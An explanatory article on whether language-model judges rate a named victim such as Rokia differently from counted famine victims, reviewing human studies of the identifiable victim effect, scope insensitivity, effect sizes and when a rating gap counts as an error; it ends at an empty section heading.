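# Do Language-Model Judges Rate a Named Victim Differently from Many Counted Ones?

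## What a language-model judge is and what is being asked of it

Suppose a charity receives two appeals for food aid. One describes Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali who is desperately poor and may starve. The other describes food shortages in Malawi that affect more than three million children. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) took both descriptions from Save the Children's website and showed them to human donors. Here, before any staff member reads the appeals, the charity sends each one to a language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of writing to predict how a text continues, and tells it to reply with a score.

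A model in that position is a language-model judge, which scores, ranks or classifies a text on request, in place of or alongside a human rater. Rokia is an identified victim, a particular person in need, usually with a name, an age or a story. The children in Malawi are statistical victims, people in need whom a text describes only by their number or rate. Experiments on people have often, though not always, found a stronger response to an identified victim than to statistical victims with the same need, and psychologists call this the identifiable victim effect. Whether judges show it too depends on what the instruction asks them to rate and on which difference between the two texts changes the score.

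### From a text to a score

A judge needs an instruction and something to judge, and it returns an output. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, write the input as P = (I, Q, R), where I is the instruction, Q a question and R the response being judged, and the output as y = LLM(P). They include Q because most judges grade other models' answers to users' questions. When the judge rates an appeal, R is the appeal, and Q can be as simple as "Which causes should we fund this month?"

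*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reproduces a working instruction for a judge. It tells the model that it is an expert evaluator, lists four qualities to consider (helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness), sets a scale from 0 to 100 and allows only a single integer as the reply. If Rokia's appeal scored 82 and the Malawi appeal 76, nobody could tell from the output why they differed by six points. Some judges return more than a number. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026), the models gave a score from 0 to 5, an accept-or-reject verdict, a rationale and a set of flags, in a fixed format that software can read. A rationale is useful, but the model generates it too, and it may not name what actually affected the score.

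The method described so far is scoring, or pointwise judging, in which the judge reads one text and returns a number. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads two texts and picks one. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) defines it as a function that takes an instruction and two responses, r_m and r_n, and returns either m or n. Some versions allow a tie, and *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) also recognises a listwise form, in which the judge handles a longer list at once. According to Ye and colleagues, contextual details easily sway a score when there is no reference answer to measure against. A famine appeal has no reference answer, so this concern applies to scoring one.

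When the judge scores appeals, it reads Rokia's in one call and the Malawi appeal in another, so it never sees the one child and the three million together. Psychologists call this separate evaluation. Pairwise comparison is joint evaluation, in which the judge sees both appeals side by side. It produces a count of how often the judge prefers Rokia's appeal, with no scores to subtract.

Both formats are in regular use, mostly to judge the output of other models. According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), pairwise comparison is used in preference collection, where developers gather verdicts on which of two answers is better and train models on them. Single scores are used for rubric-based grading, educational feedback and reward modelling, which produces the score that a model is trained to increase. Kapetanovic and colleagues describe production systems in which judges score outputs, filter content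 and decide whether a draft goes back for revision.

At least one institution has been more cautious where people's careers are at stake. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) added model-written reviews to the human ones for its 2026 conference, but ruled out numerical ratings from the models and any automated decision to accept or reject. Biswas and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that the system detected scientific weaknesses substantially better than a simple model-written review did.

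It is much less clear how often language-model judges are given famine appeals to rate. *Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026) lists medical triage, grant evaluation, content moderation and charitable-giving advice among the roles that models are taking on. For this list, the preprint cites a study of cognitive biases and a simulated clinic, neither of which documents a charity or grant-maker using such a system.

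### Three things a judge may have to rate

Whoever writes the instruction can have the judge rate quite different things about the same appeal:

- Severity, or how serious the harm is. Hunger among three million children is a larger harm than the hunger of one.
- Help, or how much the case deserves, whether as a sum of money, a priority or a place in a queue.
- Appeal quality, or how good or persuasive the text is. A rating of persuasiveness is partly a prediction about readers.

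The answers can differ without contradicting each other. A judge might rate the famine as the graver harm, recommend the same five-dollar donation for either cause because five dollars buys about as much food in both places, and still rate Rokia's text as the better appeal. Charities also expect a single child to make the better appeal when they use a poster child to raise money for a general cause, a practice that Small and colleagues mention.

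Experiments on the identifiable victim effect were not designed to separate these questions. Small and colleagues had people choose a donation of $0 to $5 and then answer five questions on a scale from 1 to 5: how upsetting the situation was, how sympathetic they had felt, how much moral responsibility they had to help, how touched they were, and how appropriate it was to give money. The answers were consistent enough for the researchers to combine them into one measure of feelings. Combining them is sensible for studying donors, but it would confuse a study of judges, because "upsetting" is closer to a question about severity, "appropriate to give" is about help, and "touched" comes close to measuring whether the appeal worked.

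Raiyan used the five questions in seven of the ten experiments in what appears to be the largest study of the effect in language models, with 51,955 trials on 16 models. The preprint's method section describes the model as an independent evaluator for a philanthropic organisation, but the prompts in the appendix make it a donor that has just earned $5.00 for completing a survey and may give away any part of it. One variant in the first experiment is closer to judging, since the model advises a person on how much of their five dollars to donate, but it too is about help and doesn't cover severity or appeal quality.

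Other work bears only indirectly on the remaining questions. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026), models rated people's moral character on a 9-point scale. In scenarios of minor harm, the ratings rose when the person was a victim, by 0.5 points for DeepSeek V3.1 and 1.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Being a victim evidently affects some moral ratings, but the models were rating the person, not the harm. In *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026), a language model labelled the persuasion strategies in dialogues about charitable donation. The strategy labels alone predicted the outcome only slightly better than guessing (0.58 on a measure where 0.5 is chance). A model's labels for the techniques in an appeal may therefore be of little use in predicting what readers will do.

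### When only the wording changes

A framing effect is a change of judgment caused by wording when the facts described are the same. *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) gives the standard example. In it, 152 people imagined a disease outbreak that would kill 600 people if nothing were done, and chose between two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody, which also saves 200 on average. Most respondents (72 per cent) chose the certain option.

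The companion problem described the same disease and programmes in terms of deaths. Under one programme, 400 people would die for certain. Under the other, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. This time the majority preferred the gamble.

The two hunger appeals describe different facts, one child and three million children, so a judge that scores them differently may be responding to the facts rather than the framing. A proper framing test would describe the same three million children twice, once as a bare number and once through a single girl among them. A difference in scores between those two texts would be a framing effect, while a difference between the original appeals may or may not include one.

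### The size of the gap

The identifiability gap is the mean response to the identified version minus the mean response to the statistical version. It has to be a difference of means because a model can return different scores for the same prompt.

Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, partly determines how much the scores vary. The model computes a raw value z for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software draws a token with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. As T falls, the software draws the most likely token more often, and at T = 0 it always picks that token.

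The choice of temperature can change the gap between two ratings a good deal. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model answers "4" to Rokia's appeal 60 per cent of the time and "3" otherwise, and does the reverse for the Malawi appeal. The means are 3.6 and 3.4, a gap of 0.2. At temperature 0 the same model always answers "4" to Rokia and "3" to Malawi, a gap of a full point. Zero temperature can also hide a gap. If the model answers "4" 90 per cent of the time for one appeal and 60 per cent for the other, and "3" otherwise, the gap is 0.3 at temperature 1, but at temperature 0 it answers "4" to both and the gap disappears. Researchers therefore often test several settings. Raiyan used 0 and 0.7, and Kapetanovic and colleagues used four values from 0 to 2.

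A base model has had only pretraining, in which it learns to continue text, so it may continue a judge's instruction with more instructions instead of a score. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further to follow instructions, so it is the natural choice for a judge. Raiyan tested both versions of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, at two sizes, and the smaller base model often failed to answer in the required format. Comparing a base model with its tuned version gives only a hint of what the later training adds because, as Raiyan acknowledges, the two can also differ in their data and in other respects.

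A gap in points is hard to read on its own, because 0.3 points is a lot on some scales and nothing on others. Researchers usually convert it to Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by their pooled standard deviation:

d = (M_identified − M_statistical) / s_pooled

s_pooled = √[((n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two sets of scores, and n₁ and n₂ are the number of scores in each. If the mean score is 4.0 for Rokia's appeal and 3.7 for the Malawi appeal, and each set has a standard deviation of 1.2, the pooled standard deviation is also 1.2 and d = 0.3 / 1.2 = 0.25. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly drawn score for Rokia's appeal will be higher than one for the Malawi appeal about 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the means were equal.

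The size of d depends on the standard deviation as well as the difference in means. If the standard deviation were 0.3 instead of 1.2, the same 0.3-point difference would give d = 1.0. A model that gives nearly the same score on every run has a very small standard deviation, so d can be large even when hardly anyone would notice the difference on the scale itself.

### The name, the single victim and the number

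Rokia's appeal has a name in it. It also concerns only one victim, while the Malawi appeal contains a very large number. Any of these could produce the gap, and comparing the two texts cannot separate them, however many times the model repeats the task. Each needs its own test, with texts that lie between the two appeals. The scores below are invented, for three imaginary judges:

| Text | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
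|---|---|---|---|
| One named child | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| One unnamed child | 3.7 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Eight unnamed children | 3.7 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| Three million unnamed children | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

Every judge shows the same gap of 0.3 between the top and bottom rows, but Judge A responds to the name, Judge B to there being one victim, and Judge C to the increase from eight to three million. Real effects can also offset each other. A judge that adds half a point for a name and half a point for a large number would show no gap, so it would look unbiased in a test with only the two original appeals.

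Raiyan's materials include several of these intermediate texts: an unnamed child at a medical centre, Rokia at a medical centre with a short biography, eight unnamed children, and eight children with a name and biography each. The last text tests whether names still raise the response when there is more than one victim. A separate series varies the number of victims from 1 to 3,000,000. Its text for one victim introduces a six-year-old named Amara, while the example for 100,000 children names nobody, so a drop in donations between the two could come from the missing name as easily as from the larger number.

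## How people respond to named and counted victims

The economist Thomas Schelling described the contrast in 1968, before psychologists tested it. He wrote that strangers will flood the post office with small change for a six-year-old girl with brown hair who needs an operation to live until Christmas. But hardly anyone will cry or write a cheque if, without a sales tax, Massachusetts hospitals will get worse and a few more patients will die.

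Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, quote this passage and add the real case of Jessica McClure, an 18-month-old who spent 58 hours in a well in Texas in 1987. The public sent her family more than $700,000, which could have saved hundreds of lives if spent on preventive health care for children. Jessica differed from a statistical victim in many ways, and her case can't show which of them led people to give so much.

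### Four candidate causes

Jenni and Loewenstein listed four such differences. A victim like Jessica is vivid, because the news supplies details of her life. Her death is certain if nobody acts, while statistical deaths are only probable. She is also the entire group at risk (the "reference group"), so saving her saves 100 per cent of it. Finally, people decide to help her after the accident, whereas they usually make decisions about statistical victims before one.

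To separate these causes, the researchers wrote pairs of scenarios that differed mainly in one of them. In the first study, 86 people rated how important it was to remove the risk in each scenario, on a scale from 1 to 5. They didn't have to give anything, so their task was closer to a judge's than the tasks in most of the later experiments. The last three columns show how many people rated the first scenario higher, the second higher, or both the same.

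| Possible cause | First scenario | Second scenario | First higher | Second higher | Same |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vividness | A young secretary, hurt in a crash on her way to see her parents | An anonymous person, hurt in the same crash | 8 | 13 | 64 |
| Certainty | Exactly ten people will die from contaminated yogurt | About ten people will die from an allergy to a yogurt | 26 | 6 | 54 |
| Share of the group | A programme saves 25 of the 25 people who die at one interchange | A programme saves 25 of the 50,000 who die on all roads | 44 | 13 | 29 |
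| Timing | Someone has already been in contact with a pesticide | Someone is about to be | 12 | 24 | 50 |

People gave higher ratings to preventing certain deaths and to saving a larger share of a group. Another 41 people saw both scenarios in each pair side by side. The preference for saving the larger share remained (21 people against 3, with 17 indifferent), but the preference for preventing certain deaths mostly disappeared (11 against 8). Jenni and Loewenstein concluded that people consciously endorse the first preference but hold the second without intending to.

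The researchers were surprised that vividness had not shown an effect, so they tested it again with 121 visitors to Pittsburgh's airport. This time the victim was a man or woman trapped in a parking garage after an earthquake, and visitors rated how strongly they supported closing a busy nearby highway to reduce the danger. One group read only that rescuers had found "a man" or "a woman". A second group read about a particular person, such as Bob Wright, a 42-year-old teacher with a wife and a small son, and a third also saw a photograph. Support for closing the road didn't differ reliably between the three groups.

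The share of the group saved mattered again, though less clearly. Visitors gave a higher priority to a project that would save two pedestrians a year when the text described them as two of four deaths rather than two of 1,700 (p just under 0.06). Jenni and Loewenstein admit that a programme that saves 25 people out of 25 may look more effective or more believable. A name and a life story had no measurable effect in the experiment that tested them most directly, though the results don't rule out that vividness would have mattered with a more sympathetic victim.

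### A chosen victim with no name

Even a name carries information, such as the victim's sex, and people may respond to that instead of to the victim being a particular person. In *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, Small and Loewenstein (2003) avoided this problem by telling donors nothing about the victim. They varied only whether someone had already chosen the victim.

Their first experiment used a version of the dictator game, in which one player decides how to split a sum with another. Students at Carnegie Mellon University each received $10 in tokens, then drew cards to determine which half of them would keep the money and which half would lose it. Each student who kept the money could give some to a student who had lost it, whom they knew only by a number. In one condition the giver drew that number before deciding how much to give, and in the other just afterwards.

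Givers who had already drawn a number gave $3.42 on average, compared with $2.12 for those who had not yet drawn one. Cohen's d, calculated from the means and standard deviations, is about 0.6. In the first group, 46 per cent gave $5 or more, compared with 19 per cent in the second. The proportion who gave nothing was about the same in both groups.

The second experiment took place at shopping centres, the airport and other public places in Pittsburgh. After 234 people had each earned $5 for a survey, they received a letter from Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds houses, asking for money towards a home for one of four needy families. Half of the letters said the charity had already chosen the family, and the others said it would choose later. Neither version identified the family. People gave an average of $2.93 when the letter said the family had been chosen and $2.33 when it said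 the choice would come later, an effect size (d) of about 0.26.

Small and Loewenstein suspected that a definite victim arouses more emotion, but they found no evidence that it does. They had 42 students each read one of the two letters. Those who read the "already chosen" version reported no more sympathy or responsibility than the others, were no more likely to have imagined the family's situation, and had no more trust that the money would go to a house. The researchers point out that reading about a donation is less involving than making one, so this check could easily have missed a real difference in feeling.

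### Rokia and the famine figures

The contrast between Rokia and the famine statistics was much stronger than a change of tense. Small and colleagues used it in four studies in Pennsylvania. Each time, they paid people $5 to complete a survey and then invited them to donate some of the money. In the first study, of 121 people, those who read about Rokia gave an average of $2.83 and those who read the statistics gave $1.17.

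Half of the participants read a short lesson before the appeal explaining that people react more strongly to specific individuals than to statistics, with Jessica McClure as the example. After the lesson, the average donation was $1.36 for Rokia and $1.26 for the famine. The lesson removed nearly all of the gap because people gave less to Rokia, while donations for the famine barely rose.

One possible explanation is that people took the lesson as a hint that they were about to give too much. In a second study, the researchers told some people that others give more to identified victims and told the rest that others give less to statistical victims. The wording made no difference, and average donations were between $1.00 and $1.43 in every condition.

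A third study put Rokia's story and the statistics in the same letter. Donations averaged $1.43, compared with $2.38 for Rokia's story alone and $1.14 for the statistics alone.

The fourth study kept the same appeals but changed what people did beforehand. Some did calculations, such as how far an object moving at five feet a minute travels in 360 seconds. Others wrote down how words like "baby" made them feel. People who had done calculations gave Rokia $1.19 on average, while those who had written about feelings gave her $2.34. Donations to the statistical victims were close to $1.50 in both groups.

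Small and colleagues explain these results with two modes of thinking, one quick and emotional, the other slow and deliberate. An identified victim arouses sympathy through the first mode, and deliberation can weaken that sympathy. Statistics arouse little sympathy to begin with, so deliberation can't reduce it much, and it doesn't add any. The researchers also consider a simpler reason for the result of the combined letter, which is that any donation may seem too small to matter next to millions of hungry people. They ran the fourth study to test deliberation without that effect, using sums about moving objects, which shouldn't make a donation seem smaller.

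In the first study, people who read about Rokia did not score significantly higher on the combined measure of feelings than people who read the statistics (p = 0.18). The best-known demonstration of the effect in people therefore found a difference in how much they gave, but no clear difference on the kind of scale that a language-model judge would use.

### One child or eight

Rokia is both identified and a single victim. Kogut and Ritov (2005) tested these features separately by describing either one sick child or eight, with or without names, ages and photographs. Participants read that the children would die unless money was raised for an expensive drug, then stated how much they would contribute. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* and reported the average amounts from both versions. Participants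 in the original could name any amount, while those in the repeat chose a whole-dollar amount from $0 to $5, so the columns can be compared only by the pattern within each one.

| Text | Kogut and Ritov (2005) | Majumder and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One identified child | 52.96 | $2.75 |
| One unidentified child | 36.06 | $2.85 |
| Eight identified children | 29.95 | $2.72 |
| Eight unidentified children | 45.37 | $2.70 |

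In the original study, with 112 students at the Hebrew University, identifying the victims raised contributions for one child (d = 0.62) but not for eight, a pattern called the singularity effect. The eight children received less when identified, but that difference was not statistically reliable. Averaged over both group sizes, identification made no clear difference. The size of the effect for one child is also uncertain, because the raw means and standard deviations give a d of only about 0.26. The original test probably used transformed amounts, a common way to limit the influence of a few very large answers.

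Kogut and Ritov attributed the effect to distress. Identification greatly increased reported distress for one child (d = 0.99) but not for eight, and sympathy and compassion didn't show the same pattern. On their account, people perceive a single person as a coherent unit and find a group more distant. People may also turn their attention away from a group's suffering because it is so unpleasant to think about.

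Small and colleagues summarise another experiment, in which Kogut and Ritov compared separate and joint evaluation. People who could give only to the single child or only to the group gave more to the child. People who saw both gave similar amounts to each, and gave less overall. If language-model judges behaved the same way, a gap between the scores of two appeals rated separately could disappear when the judge compares them directly.

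Majumder and colleagues had far more participants. They recruited 2,003 Americans through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and kept 1,835 after applying exclusion rules they had set in advance. About half were in the four original conditions, and the rest read about children described as American or Russian. Identification made no difference to contributions for one child (d = −0.05, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.23 to 0.13) or for eight (d = 0.01). Average distress was 5.03 out of 7 for the identified child and 5.04 for the unidentified one.

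The researchers mention several differences that might explain the failure. Their participants were American adults recruited online instead of Israeli students. The researchers also used photographs with distorted faces, which Kogut and Ritov had supplied but advised against using. The $5 limit may also have produced a ceiling effect, where responses pile up at the top of the scale and information is lost. In one of the added conditions, about 36 per cent of people chose the full $5.

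The limit is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because participants using the same scale showed a different bias, offering $2.80 for eight American children and $2.22 for eight Russian ones. They also offered no more for eight children than for one, even though the drug would cost $500,000 in either case, so each dollar would do eight times as much good for the group. Majumder and colleagues suggest that this may itself count as peculiar decision-making. It is scope insensitivity, a response that grows too little, or not at all, with the number of people affected.

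### When the number grows

Dickert, Västfjäll and colleagues (2015), in *Scope insensitivity*, write the possible responses to a growing number of victims as simple formulas. Let X be the response to one victim and N the number of victims. If every life counts equally, the total response is

R = X × N

so a hundred victims receive a hundred times the response to one. Psychophysical numbing, the shrinking value placed on each life as the number of lives at risk grows, has the form

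R = X × N^b, with 0 < b < 1

With b = 0.5, for example, a hundred victims receive ten times the response to one, and ten thousand receive a hundred times. The total still rises, but each of the hundred counts for a tenth as much as a lone victim and each of the ten thousand for a hundredth. A third formula describes a collapse of compassion:

R = X × N^(−b), with 0 < b < 1

Under the third formula, the total response falls as victims are added. With b = 0.5 again, a hundred victims together receive a tenth of the response that one victim receives. A judge that follows this formula scores the larger disaster lower, whereas one that follows the second still scores it higher, though not by enough.

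The term psychophysical numbing comes from Fetherstonhaugh and others (1997), who asked people about aid that would save 4,500 refugees. Participants thought the aid was more beneficial in a camp of 11,000 than in one of 250,000. The experiment varied only the share of the camp saved, about 41 per cent against 2 per cent, so it doesn't directly measure how the response grows with the number of lives saved. The result is much like Jenni and Loewenstein's. Dickert and colleagues suggest that a share is easier to judge than a number, because saving 80 per cent of people is obviously good, while saving 80 people could be impressive or disappointing depending on how many needed help.

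Some evidence favours the third formula, even with surprisingly few victims. Västfjäll and others (2014) reported that compassion fell as soon as more than one child was in danger. *A Sorrow Shared Is a Sorrow Halved* (Konis, Haran and colleagues, 2016) describes a related experiment in which some people could give to one starving child, some to another, and some to both together. People felt less and gave less when there were two children than when there was one.

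Besides the difficulty of feeling sympathy for a group, Dickert and colleagues propose that donors like to feel their help makes a difference, and that thinking about the victims they can't reach makes helping seem futile. A judge that only rates severity isn't donating anything, so this explanation wouldn't easily apply to it.

### Judging a harm

Most of these experiments measured help, but Nordgren and McDonnell (2011), in *The Scope-Severity Paradox*, had people judge the harm itself, so their work is the closest human counterpart to a language model rating severity. According to Cognition and Culture's *The scope-severity paradox*, a blog post about the research, 60 people read about a financial adviser who had betrayed his clients and judged how serious the crime was and how long he should spend in jail. Those who read about 30 victims judged the crime significantly less serious than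 those who read about 3.

Participants also described how they imagined one of the victims, and gave about three fewer traits when there were 30 victims. Nordgren and McDonnell took this as a sign that people picture the members of a large group less vividly. In another experiment, they made the victims more individually identifiable. The paradox disappeared, but people recommended the same punishment whatever the number of victims, rather than a heavier one for the larger crime.

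The researchers looked for the same pattern in 136 American poisoning cases that juries decided between 2000 and 2009. Punitive damages were higher when a defendant's negligence had harmed fewer people. These were real decisions, but the cases were not assigned at random. In *multiple killers face lower penalties*, the TUC, the British trade union federation, relays Ben Goldacre's caveat that cases with many victims may involve larger companies with better lawyers and lines of responsibility that are easier to deny.

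Konis and colleagues tested similar judgments with everyday wrongs. In their first experiment, 127 people read about a dentist who postponed treating one, three or ten patients in pain so that he could go fishing. Participants stated the lowest fair compensation for each patient and how strongly they supported a lawsuit and the suspension of his licence.

| Patients | Average compensation per patient | Support for sanctions |
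|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,562 | 5.72 |
| 3 | 981 | 3.23 |
| 10 | 1,444 | 4.15 |

Support for sanctions was lower when more patients suffered, which is the same paradox. The compensation figures are less paradoxical because the total still rose with the number harmed. Multiplying the figures by the number of patients gives about 2,900 for three and 14,400 for ten. Each victim counted for less, as in psychophysical numbing, but the group counted for more. A judge could likewise give different answers depending on whether it is told to consider each victim or the whole event.

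A dentist with only one patient waiting could easily have treated that patient before leaving, so he may deserve more blame. Konis and colleagues removed this difference in how easily the victims could be helped in a second experiment, with 91 people, in which a financial adviser left work early without acting on a warning and each client lost $2,500. Ratings of hurt, broken trust and guilt averaged 6.34 out of 10 for a single client, 5.55 for five clients who didn't know each other and 5.91 for five who invested together. The single client was as anonymous as the others, so identification can't explain the difference in ratings. However, the researchers asked about each client's experience, and a lower rating for each client doesn't imply a lower rating for the event as a whole.

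In the third experiment, the participants were themselves the victims. Students received false feedback on a task, and those who believed that only they had been deceived felt worse and judged the deception more immoral than those who knew that others had been deceived too. People are hardly less identifiable to themselves when the same thing happens to others, so here too the number of victims seems to matter separately from identification.

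The order in which people compare wrongs may also matter. A conference poster, *Reluctance to Downplay Harm* (2022), presents evidence that people condemn a greater and a lesser wrong more similarly if they evaluate the greater one first. The proposed reason is that people are reluctant to condemn the second wrong less harshly, because doing so seems to belittle it.

### How well the findings have held up

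The overall evidence that people help identified victims more is much weaker than the individual published experiments suggest. In a 2016 meta-analysis, Lee and Feeley combined 41 effects from 22 experiments and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, which corresponds to a d of about 0.10 with groups of equal size. The effect was almost zero in the three studies with the greatest statistical power, one of which had 12,802 participants and a correlation of 0.004.

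Even 0.05 may be too high, because journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect, so an average of published results tends to exaggerate it. In 2023, Maier and others reanalysed the same studies with methods that allow for this publication bias. Majumder and colleagues report the corrected estimate as a correlation of 0.002, with an interval from 0 to 0.004. The data were about 15 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. Maier and others also repeated the experiment with Rokia and the famine statistics, and found no support for the effect.

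Majumder and colleagues list other recent results in a table they call incomplete. Moche and Västfjäll found no overall effect of identification in three studies with 1,508 people. Hart and others found no significant difference between appeals about one victim and appeals about many. Hagman and others found more compassion for eight children than for one, and in another study three adults attracted more help than one. But Morvinski and Gordon-Hecker found that adding a photograph increased donations, although their results didn't fit the singularity effect.

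Identification may still matter even if its average effect is near zero. It could raise giving for some victims and lower it for others, or work only in certain settings. But the evidence no longer supports treating the large differences in the early experiments as the normal human response. Those differences came from samples of roughly a hundred people, and the later studies that were best able to detect the effect mostly did not find it. The judgments of harm deserve similar caution, because the experiments with the crooked adviser, the dentist and the careless adviser had only 60, 127 and 91 participants.

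Scope insensitivity has replicated better than the singularity effect. People who offer the same amount for one child as for eight are ignoring the number of children, even though they show no preference for the single child. Similarly, Gordon-Hecker and others found in 2024 that empathy depended on how much pain each person felt and not on how many people were in pain.

### What a model could have inherited

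If the estimate by Maier and others is right, the average person shows almost no preference for identified victims. Language models learn from human writing, but they would then have very little such bias to inherit, so inherited bias may not be the explanation if a model rates a named child higher than a large group.

Language models learn from what people write, which can differ from how people respond. Charities build appeals around single children, and journalists tell the stories of victims like Jessica McClure in detail. A model trained on such texts could learn to associate one named child with sympathy and generosity, regardless of how much readers gave. Its training text may also include psychology research on the identifiable victim effect. By February 2024, Google Scholar listed 1,019 citations of Kogut and Ritov's paper on one child or eight, and many academic texts describe the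 effect as an established fact. A model could reproduce the effect just because its training text often reports that people behave this way.

A model that reproduced average human giving would show little or no gap. A model that reproduced the early studies would show a large gap for one child and a small one or none for eight, and would treat the two appeals more equally when it saw them together. A close match to the famous experiments would therefore be better evidence that a model had learned the published findings than that it responds to victims as people do.

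Language-model judges that rate severity could have inherited something else from people, either a weak response to the number of victims or even a tendency to rate a wrong as less severe when it harms more people. The evidence that people respond weakly to numbers is reasonably good. The evidence that they give lower ratings consists of a few small experiments and a set of jury verdicts with more than one possible explanation.

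## When a difference in rating is an error

Calling the gap between the two hunger appeals a bias takes a view about what the scores should have been. The usual argument has three premises:

1. The two texts describe the same need.
2. The judge's task was to rate that need.
3. A name doesn't change a need.

If all three premises are true, the two texts should get the same rating, and any gap is an error. How people behave can't settle whether a gap is an error, because how common a response is doesn't show whether it is justified. Each premise needs to be checked separately, and the first is false for the appeals about Rokia and Malawi.

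### One child and three million

A judge that gave both appeals 80 out of 100 for severity would have an identifiability gap of zero and would still be badly wrong, because three million hungry children are in greater need than one. Equal ratings are correct only for two descriptions of the same victims, so it helps to separate three standards:

- Invariance: the rating stays the same when the text describes the same victim with or without a name.
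- Monotonicity: the rating doesn't fall when the number of victims rises and nothing else changes.
- Proportionality: N times as many victims get N times the rating.

If r(N) is the rating for N victims, monotonicity means that r(M) ≥ r(N) whenever M > N. Proportionality means that r(N) = N × r(1), which counts every life equally.

A judge can meet one standard and fail another. Suppose four judges recommend how much money to send to sick children who all need the same treatment at the same cost. The last two columns compare the texts about unnamed children.

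| Judge | One named child | One unnamed child | Eight unnamed children | Invariance | Monotonicity | Proportionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | $50 | $50 | $50 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| E | $60 | $50 | $400 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| F | $50 | $50 | $30 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| G | $50 | $50 | $400 | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Judge D never gives less to a larger group, but it gives only $6.25 for each of the eight children. Judge E correctly gives eight children eight times as much as one, and it adds $10 for a name. A test that compared only the named child with the eight unnamed ones would find a gap of $0 for Judge D, −$340 for Judge E and $20 for Judge F. Judge F would appear to favour the named child, although only Judge E gives more for a name.

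These judges answer in dollars, which have no upper limit. A judge that scores from 0 to 100 can't satisfy proportionality over a range as wide as one to three million. If one hungry child scores 1, a hundred children score 100, and a larger group can't score any higher. If three million children score 100, one child should score about 0.00003, which a judge restricted to whole numbers has to round to 0. A scale from 1 to 5 covers an even narrower range, and because it has no zero, a 4 doesn't mean twice as much as a 2.

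A judge might reasonably use a logarithmic scale, adding a fixed number of points for every tenfold increase in victims. If one child scores 20 and each factor of ten adds 10 points, three million children score about 85. Scores like these rise slowly and look like psychophysical numbing, but a judge could produce them while counting every child equally. A small increase on a bounded scale is therefore weak evidence of error. It is much stronger evidence if the score falls as victims are added, or stays the same when it is well below the top of the scale. To test whether answers rise in proportion to the number of victims, a researcher needs a measure with no upper limit, such as a sum of money.

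Proportionality is also more open to dispute than the other two standards. Dickert and colleagues point out that it assumes each further life costs the same to save. If a lorry can supply ten villages for little more than the cost of supplying one, the right amount of aid grows more slowly than the number of victims. They also describe a second defensible formula, in which the response is proportional up to a threshold and then rises faster because further deaths threaten the survival of the whole group. Monotonicity holds in all these cases.

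Even monotonicity applies to the two original appeals only if we assume that many of the children in the Malawi appeal are in as much danger as Rokia. She may starve, while the food shortages in that appeal affect three million children, perhaps some of them mildly. But the assumption is very probably true, so a lower severity rating for the whole famine would be hard to defend.

### What the judge had to rate

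The second premise is false whenever the instruction is to rate something other than need. If the instruction is to rate how moving an appeal is, for example, a higher score for Rokia's text is not an error.

How much money an appeal will raise, by contrast, is a factual question, and the correct gap between two appeals is the gap real donors would show. The best recent estimates put the average effect in humans close to zero, so a judge that predicted far larger donations for the named child could easily be wrong. That would be a bad forecast about donors, which is a different fault from undervaluing the children in the other appeal.

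The argument that a difference in rating is bias is strongest when the judge rates severity. Hunger does the same damage to a girl whether or not a text names her, so naming her shouldn't change the rating. A rating of the harm to each victim should also stay the same as the number of victims grows, while a rating of the whole emergency shouldn't fall and should normally rise. A judge that gives one child and eight children the same score may be insensitive to scope, or it may be rating the harm to each child.

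How much a case deserves help depends partly on what the help can do. If $5 feeds one child for a week whether it goes to Rokia or to famine relief, it does the same good in both cases, however many children remain hungry. A judge that rates the famine lower because $5 is a tiny share of the total need makes the same mistake as donors who see helping as futile because they can't reach everyone.

A single child sometimes has the better claim on a small gift. If Rokia needs a $5 medicine, and the only way to help in Malawi is a $50,000 shipment, then $5 cures her and buys nothing in Malawi unless other donors pay the rest. With a budget of $50,000, the shipment has the better claim, since one girl can't use that much medicine. A judge can therefore be right to recommend different amounts for the two appeals, but only if it has information about what the help costs and how much of it the recipients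 in each appeal can use.

### What comes with a name

A name doesn't change how hungry a victim is, but the details given with it, such as Rokia's age in her appeal, may be relevant. *Counting Years of Life* (2026) suggests that when we can't save everyone, how many more years each person can expect to live should matter. On that view, a seven-year-old has more to lose than a victim of unknown age, who could be seventy. A name and a photograph may also be evidence that the charity has found the child and can get help to her.

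In both examples, the judge would be right to respond to the information, and the name would be incidental. An unnamed girl described as having the same age and access to aid should get the same rating.

### Whether identified people have a stronger claim

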